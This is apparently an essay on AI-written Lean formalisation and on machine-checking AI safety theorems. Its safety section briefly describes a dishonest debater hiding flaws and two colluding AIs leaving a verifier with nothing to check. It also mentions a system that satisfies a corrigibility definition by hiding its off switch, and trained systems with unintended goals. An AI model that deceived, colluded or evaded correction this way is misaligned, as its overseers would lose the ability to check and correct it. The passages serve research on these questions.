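The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely identical spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016 and, with four colleagues, in dimension 24 soon afterwards. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate visiting her university in Lausanne, started formalising the eight-dimensional proof. The Sphere Packing Project grew into a typical Lean collaboration, with a blueprint, a public repository and weekly meetings called packathons.

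In late 2025 the company Math, Inc. offered the project the help of its AI system, Gauss, which filled 30 `sorry` placeholders, including an integral the team had struggled with for months. Then the company stopped submitting results, and the maintainers assumed it had lost interest. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him Gauss had finished the proof.

According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Gauss finished the remaining work in five days, when the team had expected it to take another six months. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, starting from the published paper. The code reached 500,000 lines, about the length of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took 20 work-years. Gauss later cut the sphere-packing code to about 200,000 lines.

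The maintainers first made sure the proof was genuine. They had written the basic definitions themselves, so they could check that Gauss had not changed any. They also checked the axioms and looked for code that might tamper with Lean, and a colleague, David Renshaw, ran `lean4checker`. They then announced the result jointly with the company.

They did not merge the code as it stood. Their editorial standards are fairly strict, though less so than mathlib's, and they wanted to shorten, generalise and reorganise Gauss's work first. They called this a "gargantuan" goal and asked volunteers to help at packathons. An essay quoted on the forum Tildes predicts that few will want to help, because Math, Inc. already has the credit for the first formal proof and mathematicians give little credit for tidying up. Its author expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer, mathlib, and an unreadable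 one that people know only to be correct.

### Thirteen million lines in eleven days

Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September 2026. Kevin Buzzard had launched a community effort to formalise the theorem in 2024, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the whole proof in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University. Much like a blueprint in a human project, it kept a shared graph of theorem statements and showed which ones still needed proofs.

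The agents also reviewed one another's work, according to Anthropic's technical report *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, an agent abandoned its planned proof of one step when a second agent pointed out a mistake in the plan. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

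That statement matches the one in mathlib, so readers have very little to check if they only want to know that the theorem is true. Reusing the other 29,510 theorems takes much more work. The proof depends on deep results by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others, but the agents proved these only in the special cases they needed. Mathlib's reviewers would ask for more general versions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

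Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were now robust enough to build on, because Claude's formalization of the theorem had many layers. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though it shows what formalization can now do.

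### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing new results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal model produced them and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%.

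Leech and his co-authors report that 42% of the papers had a complete Lean proof, while Buzzard, writing on Xena, reports that about 45% had at least some Lean code. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none had Lean code. Lean would have caught such an error, but one mistake is little evidence of how reliable the other unformalised papers are.

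A person can sometimes check what a very long proof establishes by reading a few lines. OpenAI proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial result that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded in November. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measures this difference for an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs, which contained about 20 MB of Lean. A person had to read only 0.263% of it to judge what the theorems meant, but some of that required a lot of thought. The theorems on spherical codes, sets of well-separated points on a sphere, came with 60 new definitions. The theorems on finding the closest vector in a lattice came with their own versions of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose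 solutions are easy to check. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the relevant field had checked this material.

The length of AI-written proofs is not the main obstacle to accepting a theorem. In principle, people could read the crucial parts of all the October papers, but on 12 November Buzzard wrote that many of the tests he recommends had still not been done systematically.

Formalization projects can also plan for the reading people have to do. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code and the blueprint files for a result in quantum computing. The human supervisors organised the blueprint with the agents, resolved discrepancies with the original paper and audited the output.

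### Why mathlib can't just merge it

Mathlib's reviewers need to read far more than 0.263% of a contribution, because they judge the quality of the code as well as its meaning. An AI system can now produce more code in a day than a reviewer could read in months.

AI-written code may also be much longer than it needs to be. In a February 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Myers suspected that the excess multiplies across levels. Each proof might be ten times too long, the development might have ten times as many lemmas as it needs, and its larger parts might each appear in ten slightly different versions, making the whole 1,000 times too long. He was guessing about the systems of the time, but reviewers of such code would have to find and remove repetition at every level.

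Andrew Yang asked in the same discussion what an unreadable, unmaintainable proof was worth. Buzzard replied that such proofs were a step towards AI proofs of new theorems that people can't prove and that mathlib can't yet state "because it moves too slowly". Researchers will get the definitions they need from somewhere else if mathlib lacks them, though Buzzard was not proposing that the library lower its standards.

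Rust, a programming language whose compiler also has a large volunteer community, faced the same problem and adopted rules on AI-written contributions in August 2026. Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that an existing shortage of reviewers had worsened because code had become easier to write, and that polished work no longer showed that its author had made an effort and understood it. Mathlib's reviewers spend a lot of time teaching newcomers, but nobody learns from a review if the author pastes each comment into an AI system and pastes back the answer.

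It is hard to say how much of mathlib's backlog is due to AI. In the blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman thought AI tools had contributed to the backlog but could find no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam.

### Disclosure and responsibility

The Lean community's guide for contributors requires maintainers to approve every change to mathlib, so AI-written code still needs review. But reviewers who would rather spend their time on work by human authors need to know who wrote the code. In September 2025, contributors discussed a proposal that authors should disclose their use of AI, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. Supporters compared disclosure to acknowledging a friend's help and said it would change what reviewers looked for and what feedback was useful. Niels Voss warned against disadvantaging a pull request only because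 its author had used AI, since that would give authors a reason to lie.

Some contributors instead name the AI system as a co-author in Git, the program that records every change to the code. Claude can add its own name automatically. A later thread in the Zulip Chat Archive shows that, by January 2026, mathlib contributors had credited the AI prover Aristotle this way by hand. Alex Kontorovich pointed out that the boundary between his own code and the AI's was unclear. He used Claude to look up theorem names and remind himself of Lean's syntax, then copied parts of its answers and asked whether the resulting code was still his.

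Disclosure of AI use depends on the author's honesty, and no linter can check whether an author understands a proof. A reviewer can ask the author to explain a choice of definition, but an AI system can write that explanation too.

### "Merely true"

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed sending AI-written mathematics to a separate library, which they called "merely true". The library would automatically merge, without human review, any contribution that compiled without errors, new axioms or `sorry`, even if it was narrow, poorly documented or a duplicate of something else.

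Contributors could also change or delete one another's work. Morrison and Commelin encouraged them to shorten and reorganise old proofs, whoever had written them, and planned increasingly long suspensions for vandals and people who started edit wars. Only designated maintainers could alter the automated tests.

Each time mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would save a copy of its old code, update, and delete every file that no longer compiled. AI agents could then repair and restore the deleted files. Mathlib's maintainers promise to keep old code working, but nobody would make that promise for this library.

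The rules were stricter about people than about code. An account needed an identifiable link to a person, laboratory or company, and anonymous contributors were not welcome. Nobody had needed to know who the anonymous mxdys was to accept the Busy Beaver proof, because a kernel protects against false proofs. But it can't prevent somebody from deleting a thousand true theorems from a library, so Morrison and Commelin relied on contributors having a reputation to lose.

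The blogger Thequantummilkman liked the absence of human review, because it would leave reviewers more time for mathlib, but worried that people would still have to settle disputes over deletions. Thequantummilkman suggested replacing judgement with a score and merging only changes that improved it. The score would combine the total length of the code, the number of linter violations, the compile time and the sum of the squared proof lengths. Squaring favours short proofs, since one proof of 1,000 symbols adds 1,000,000 to the sum, whereas ten proofs of 100 symbols add only 100,000. Thequantummilkman expected that the library with the best score would look strange and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula.

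A score like this could reduce repetition, but it would not show whether a definition was right. Since nobody would read the definitions before a merge, anyone who wanted to use a theorem would have to check the definitions themselves.

### A library written by AI to human plans

Tau Ceti aims for a standard between "merely true" and that of mathlib. AI systems write all of its mathematical code, which should be correct and reusable. Its developers leave explaining and refining mathematics to human-run libraries such as mathlib. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are supporting the project in its early stages.

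People decide what Tau Ceti should contain by writing roadmaps, which are plans for formalising an area of mathematics. They keep the roadmaps in a separate repository, where other people review every change. An AI agent then claims an item from a roadmap, writes the Lean code and opens a pull request. After the automated tests, AI reviewers examine the code using instructions people wrote. They have separate instructions for correctness, generality, naming, attribution and several other matters. Some of these instructions are to look for vacuous statements and for work that only moves a difficulty elsewhere. Each review ends in approval, a request for changes or a block.

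The developers limit how much a reviewer has to consider at once. A pull request can normally add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file can have at most 1,250. Contributors can't submit a pull request that depends on another unfinished one, although mathlib's authors often do. Changes to the tests and other infrastructure still need a person's approval.

| | Mathlib | "Merely true" (proposed) | Tau Ceti |
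|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | People, some with AI help | Mostly AI systems | AI systems |
| Who reviews it | People | Nobody | AI systems |
| What people decide | Whether to accept each change | Who may contribute, and how the tests work | Roadmaps, review instructions and infrastructure |
| When an update breaks old code | Contributors repair it | The library deletes it until somebody repairs it | AI agents repair it before the update goes in |

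Tau Ceti follows mathlib's design decisions but does not submit code to it. Mathlib's contributors can take code from Tau Ceti, revise it and submit it themselves, so mathlib's reviewers do not have to review everything that Tau Ceti's agents produce.

The developers describe AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first. They hope that people will come to trust the definitions as AI systems prove more theorems about them and connect them to other parts of mathematics, much as the classification of finite simple groups supports the definitions of the sporadic groups. But human review of a roadmap does not cover the definitions that an agent writes from it.

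A student could spend a year formalising a subject that an AI agent working on Tau Ceti then finishes in an afternoon. The project's developers ask students to register their plans and are willing to delete code to make room for students' work, although nobody can reserve a whole field such as differential geometry. Contributors also have to pay for the AI systems that write their code. The developers acknowledge that this could exclude people and say they don't yet know what to do about it.

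### Can language models do the reviewing?

Tau Ceti depends on AI reviewers noticing what a mathlib reviewer would notice. Xie and colleagues tested this skill with MathlibPR, a benchmark built from mathlib's pull request history. They asked models to distinguish code that was ready to merge from code that compiled but that the author later revised or that mathlib never accepted. Lean's kernel can't make this distinction because it accepts both.

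The systems tested included the language models DeepSeek and Qwen, two others specialised in formal proofs (Goedel and Kimina), and the agents Codex and Claude Code. All of them struggled to tell the two kinds of code apart, even though some could write proofs that compiled.

The test measures judgement imperfectly, because an author may abandon a good pull request or make a last small improvement to one that a maintainer would have merged anyway. Models have also improved considerably since the study, and its results do not show how well Tau Ceti's detailed instructions work. Tau Ceti's developers are building their own tests, in which people and AI systems compare different reviews of the same code. Until such tests give good results, approval by an AI reviewer is much weaker evidence of quality than approval by an experienced mathlib reviewer.

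Xie and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to develop assistants for human reviewers and to train models to write better code. An assistant doesn't need to be as good as a maintainer to be useful. It could save reviewers time by finding a duplicate lemma before they start reading, and a person would still make the final decision.

### Is an unread proof a proof?

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it in their own work. The three were objecting to programmers who hoped to prove software correct by formal methods. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026), DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to OpenAI's release, which they called "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem".

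DeMillo and Lipton begin with definitions. They argue that a computer can't find the right ones, and that an AI system may prove a theorem about the wrong objects. Their example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with flat sides gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had assumed that such shapes did not count, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excluded them.

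They also doubt that a checker removes the need for trust, and cite the soundness bugs of summer 2026. They warn that a single false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything built on it.

They think even a perfect checker would be of little use, because it provides only "a single bit" of information, verified or not verified, whereas a good proof contains ideas that readers can use on other problems. They consider a paper effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. Since human attention is limited, they consider it wrong for a company to publish hundreds of papers and expect mathematicians to sort through them.

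DeMillo and Lipton propose a test that uses the American Mathematical Society's meetings, which accept almost any reasonable abstract for a talk. A company that has solved an important problem could submit one result and send somebody to explain it, defend the definitions and answer questions. Acceptance would not certify the theorem, but a speaker who kept presenting bad results would lose the audience's respect.

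Benjamin Friedman makes a milder objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority. He thinks people gain mathematical understanding by trying to refute a claim for themselves. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't cross at more than two. Someone who only learns that Lean has accepted the proof misses that experience.

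### What mathematicians do with Lean

Some mathematicians use AI and Lean as part of the process that DeMillo and Lipton want to protect. Taylor took a Lean course in 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of lessons were enough for him to check that AI systems had formalised his papers correctly. He and a collaborator had two joint papers formalised in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026, and more than a dozen of their colleagues have since done the same.

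Taylor often works on papers of over 100 pages with five or six largely separate parts. A mistake in one part can ruin the others. If he has Lean check a part as soon as he finishes it, he can take more risks with the rest. His colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a library for their field, Banach lattices, and teaches others to contribute to it. These mathematicians understand their own arguments, so Lean helps them find mistakes without replacing that understanding. Taylor agrees that people learn the most about a theorem when they formalise it by hand to mathlib's standard.

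His experience does not justify a proof that nobody understands. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites a precedent, the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted without anyone reading the whole proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer calculation too long to check by hand, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005. The essay concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where that process would lead. Mathematicians can collectively decide to trust a proof checker after examining how it works and what it has been asked to check.

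Several of DeMillo and Lipton's more specific claims are also too strong. They predict that for truly interesting theorems, people will never finish correcting the definitions and formal provers will always report failure, but Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when they wrote this. Their example from Euler does not show that formal proof fails either. If someone defined polyhedra in Lean broadly enough to include the picture frame, Euler's formula would have no valid proof, and the failed attempts might lead them to the missing condition. Lean gives less protection against the opposite mistake, a definition so narrow that the theorem becomes trivial.

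Nanoda's failure in the Collatz case has been attributed to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the false proof exploited a different bug in each. One false theorem could spread through a library, but developers can recheck all of mathlib in minutes once they have fixed a kernel bug, whereas nobody can recheck every journal article that relied on a faulty lemma.

A proof can be valuable even if nobody understands it. Many papers prove results by assuming that some conjecture is true, and a proof of the conjecture removes that assumption from all of them at once. A formal proof also contains the steps of the argument, which people can examine. During Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, a human reviewer questioned whether the proof used the usually cited version of Mazur's argument. Claude checked the formal statements and agreed that it had followed a different argument, which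 Mazur published in 1977. Anthropic has not independently verified Claude's comments on the mathematics, but readers can check them against the code.

The objection about understanding is harder to answer. After the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians could rely on the theorem, but they could not yet apply the proof's methods to other problems without an explanation of its ideas. Anthropic also thinks formal proofs should not replace explanations written for people, but it suggests that formal checking may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-written mathematics.

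DeMillo and Lipton are also right that no one is obliged to read a Lean file. A week before OpenAI's release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group restated the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

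OpenAI consulted the group and drew on its recommendations for the release, but the results came from a model of that kind. Each paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers with questions had no named mathematician to ask. The company has promised to improve the exposition of future papers and to fund workshops where mathematicians can study the major results.

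## Which theorems in AI safety could be machine-checked?

Most research on AI safety is experimental, but some of it is mathematics, and Lean can check its proofs like any others. Since 2023 researchers have used it to check results about rational preferences, cooperation between programs and debates between AI systems. Each theorem concerns an idealised model, so people still have to judge how closely a real AI system resembles the model.

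### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge. The judge might fail to find the flaw in a long argument but recognise it when the other debater points it out. In their model, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. But the model gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

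Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the debaters' computing power too. One of their theorems concerns a long computation that repeatedly asks an oracle yes-or-no questions. The oracle stands for human judgement, and it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Putting every question to a person would take too long, so two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a verifier, Vera, follow this protocol:

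1. Alice states the probability that the oracle would answer yes to the next question.
2. If Bob accepts her figure, the protocol draws an answer at random with that probability and moves on to the next question.
3. If Bob objects, Vera consults the oracle about that question alone, decides whether Alice's figure was close enough, and ends the debate.

If Bob never objects, the last answer drawn is the result.

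Vera checks at most one step, so many small errors by Alice could go unchallenged. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε. If K is 10, errors of 0.01 at every step can shift the final probability by no more than 0.1. To estimate a probability to within about 0.01, Vera must ask the oracle the same question several thousand times. This number depends on K, not on the length of the computation.

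Irving formalised this theorem in Lean, and Eric Wieser reviewed the code. In the Zulip announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it a "fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists seven files, four of definitions and three of theorems and proofs. One definition ensures that a computation can get information about the oracle only by querying it, so Lean can count each player's queries. The formal theorem states that if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice will probably win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, an honest Bob will probably win whatever Alice does.

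The description also lists differences between the Lean version and the paper. The Lean version leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. It also assumes slightly less, because its Lipschitz condition compares other oracles only with the actual one, while the paper's compares every pair.

The theorem offers no protection if both debaters are dishonest. If Alice and Bob both want Vera to accept a false answer, Bob never objects and Vera never checks anything. The theorem also does not show that real arguments have a small K.

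According to the forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, researchers use such models to compare designs for debate and to become more confident that a design will work as intended. One known problem is that a dishonest debater can present an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol to address this, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one prover instead of two debaters. Theorems about these protocols would be natural additions to Irving's code, which he designed with follow-up results in mind.

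Irving has since formalised a result from machine learning. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) describes an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that learns to imitate a source of data so well that a given set of tests can barely tell the imitation from the source. The learned circuit's size is at most a constant times |Y| log |Y| / ε², where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the largest difference that the tests may detect. Halving ε therefore quadruples the bound. Irving cautions that the original theorem also considers how much data the algorithm needs.

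### Preferences and promises

Decision theory has a precise theorem that AI safety researchers often cite. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. They assumed four things about its preferences:

- It can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals.
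- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

One can therefore give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then the third outcome has utility 0.7.

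*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of this theorem and describes it as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment". That description overstates the result, because an agent that consistently prefers disasters can satisfy the four conditions as well as one that consistently avoids them, and the theorem gives both a utility function. The theorem also doesn't show that any trained AI system satisfies the conditions.

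A more careful example is *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*. It concerns the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The players declare their intentions through a wrapper program, and the theorem states that declaring "cooperate" is never worse than the alternative, whatever the other player does. The development has 56 Lean declarations, and the build fails if any of them starts to depend on an unexpected axiom. It explicitly states its one assumption about the outside world, that players declare what they really intend. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* proposes a wrapper of this kind for AI agents that cannot read each other's code. Lean can check what follows if the agents are truthful, but finding out whether they are is a large part of the safety problem.

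### Two programs that prove things about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose independently will both defect and get 0.

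The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a copy with one extra space. FairBot doesn't need the code to match, because it cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic (PA, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers), that the other program will cooperate with it.

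In 2014 Mihály Bárász and five colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a short proof using Löb's theorem. Here □φ is the sentence "φ has a proof in PA", which PA can express because proofs can be coded as numbers. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

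Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

1. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
4. The FairBots therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

FairBot also can't be exploited, as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

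Most of the difficulty is in proving Löb's theorem. The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". If ψ has a proof, then PA also proves this equivalent sentence. PA can also check the proof of ψ, and so prove "ψ has a proof". Together these give a proof of φ. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. The theorem assumes that PA also proves □φ → φ, so PA proves □ψ → φ. That is equivalent to ψ, so ψ has a proof, and therefore so does φ.

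### What the formal version needs

A real program can't search forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalised a version in which each program looks only for proofs of at most k symbols (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). They credit A. M. Berns with an earlier Lean library on the original version, which has no length limit.

One might try to define a program in Lean as a function that takes a program and returns a move, but Lean rejects this definition as circular. Duclaux and colleagues instead treat a program as a piece of syntax and define separately what happens when it runs. Their results rest on ten definitions, including these:

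| What needs a definition | Their choice |
|---|---|
| The axioms that programs may use | PA, plus two constants for "cooperate" and "defect", which equal 0 and 1 in one order or the other |
| The length of a proof | A count of symbols over every step, so that only finitely many proofs fit within a given limit |
| "φ has a proof of at most k symbols" | A formula of arithmetic about the numbers that code proofs |
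| A program mentioned inside a sentence | A short expression whose value is the program's code number |
| The move that a program plays | A relation that follows the program's instructions step by step |

The logic came from *Foundation*, a Lean library that already covered Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic. Even so, the new code has about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code over about two months.

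About 96,000 of those lines prove a bound on the length of one step in Löb's argument, in which PA checks the proof of ψ. The argument needs this bound when proofs have a length limit. Earlier work had assumed that the length of the check grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for two bounded FairBots to cooperate.

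They also determined how other programs play against each other. An earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, gave manually written proofs for all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program against itself. An AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again on its own. The later work covers twelve programs and settles 69 of their 78 pairings.

One result corrects a published example. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) says that DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. The result shows that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. So if its defection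 is provable, it defects, and by Löb's theorem its defection is therefore provable.

Another result settles a problem that the 2022 paper left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns bounded FairBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

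The remaining nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In one of them, FairBot's opponent cooperates only if its own search for a proof fails. To prove that the opponent cooperates, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent's search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. The Lean theorems for these pairings state both possible outcomes and the condition that decides between them.

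### What the kernel certifies

The kernel has checked a proof that, under these definitions, the two FairBots both cooperate for every k above some threshold. The proof doesn't give the threshold, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. A proof has to contain its own conclusion, so if k is smaller than the length of the sentence FairBot is trying to prove, the search fails and both programs defect. Running the search for a useful k would be impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs do instead of running them.

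The researchers then asked which programs would do well in a population where successful programs become more common. In the main experiment, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation. Lean had checked the table of outcomes used in this experiment, except for two pairings whose outcomes depend on the unsolved problem. However, ordinary software ran the simulations.

No kernel can certify that real AI agents resemble FairBot. A language model doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and one company's agent may see only another's output, not its network. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information about their opponents. Such a program can misidentify its opponent as a cooperator and be exploited. They acknowledge that much work remains to connect their "toy programs" with large neural networks.

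It is also unclear whether cooperation between AI systems would be desirable. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about collusion. If Alice and Bob could read each other's code, they might reach an agreement that leaves Vera with nothing to check.

### Which results are ready?

Some theorems already have precise statements and known proofs. One concerns logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor gives each statement a price every day, as if it were a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If a statement and its negation were both priced at 0.3 every day, a trader could repeatedly buy the pair for 0.6 and be sure of eventually receiving 1 for it, so a logical inductor can't keep setting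 such prices forever.

A formal version would need a definition of provability, which *Foundation* has, and a definition of a fast strategy, which requires a model of computing time. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared Lean library for computer science, where such a model would belong. It is not clear whether anyone has formalised logical induction.

Richens and Everitt's theorem on world models is another candidate. It says, roughly, that if an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions when someone changes how its environment works, an observer who knows its aims can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. Suppose a doctor's assistant chooses between treatment B, which cures half of all patients, and treatment A, which works only on patients with a certain gene. If the assistant switches to A once more than 5/8 of patients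 have the gene, it is acting as if A cures 80% of those with the gene, since 5/8 × 0.8 = 1/2. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments that meet certain regularity conditions, and anyone formalising it would have to define "almost all" and state those conditions precisely.

Other arguments are persuasive in ordinary language, but people disagree about their terms. Corrigibility, for example, means that an AI system accepts correction and lets people switch it off. A first attempt at a definition might be this:

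```
∀ t : ℕ, Pressed t → Halted (t + 1)
```

One could define a corrigible system as one that halts at the next step whenever somebody presses its off switch. A system that hides the switch satisfies this definition, because nobody ever presses it. Adding that the system must not influence whether people press the switch would rule out a system that people leave on because it is useful. Lean could check theorems about either definition, but it couldn't determine which one captures corrigibility.

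The coherence argument has a similar gap. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, but with less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour AI systems that behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Formalising the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is already precise, does not make this claim about competition precise.

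For some claims, finding the definition is the research problem. People worry that a trained system may have goals its developers didn't intend, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of a goal or a belief. Levine compares two approaches, one based on utility and one on prediction, and points out that behaviour alone can't always separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. If a delivery drone puts a pizza down on a motorway, it may want to reach the customer but have a bad map, or it may have a good map and want to block traffic.

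John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other. Lean could check such a theorem, but not whether the variables deserve to be called concepts, which is a question about minds and machines. The forum post *Agent foundations* explains that this field uses mathematics to understand a real-world phenomenon. A valid proof is therefore only part of what its researchers want.

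### Could a crowd do the work?

The Equational Theories Project had a clear target, separable parts, few prerequisites and an obvious measure of progress. Some safety topics come close to this:

| Topic | Clear target? | Separable parts? | Prerequisites | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings of programs such as FairBot | Yes | Yes, one pairing at a time | Little to read a result, some logic to prove it | Pairings settled |
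| Debate protocols | Yes, for published theorems | Partly, by protocol and lemma | Probability and complexity theory | Theorems proved |
| Logical induction | Yes | Partly, with a good blueprint | Logic and computability | Lemmas proved |
| Corrigibility | Not without an agreed definition | Possibly, one definition at a time | Varies with the definition | None agreed |
| Goals of trained systems | No | Not yet | Unclear | None agreed |

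Pairings of programs best suit a collaborative project. A hundred programs would make 5,050 pairings, including each program with itself, and anyone could propose a new program. Some proofs would be very short. For example, FairBot always defects against a program that always defects, because there can be no proof of the false statement that its opponent cooperates. But a long list of settled pairings might be of little use for understanding AI systems that don't work like FairBot. Contributors can make quick progress on whatever is easy to count, so the organisers would need to explain why each result matters.

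Debate has fewer separate questions but is more closely connected to a safety method people might use. A project on a published debate protocol would probably look more like the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, with a blueprint and a few dozen lemmas.

Shared definitions would help with either. A forum user complained in *lunatic at large's shortform* that game theory was almost completely absent from mathlib. A separate library, *Game Theory in Lean4*, now covers several kinds of equilibrium for finite games, so a new project would not have to start by defining a game.

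### Who would approve the definitions?

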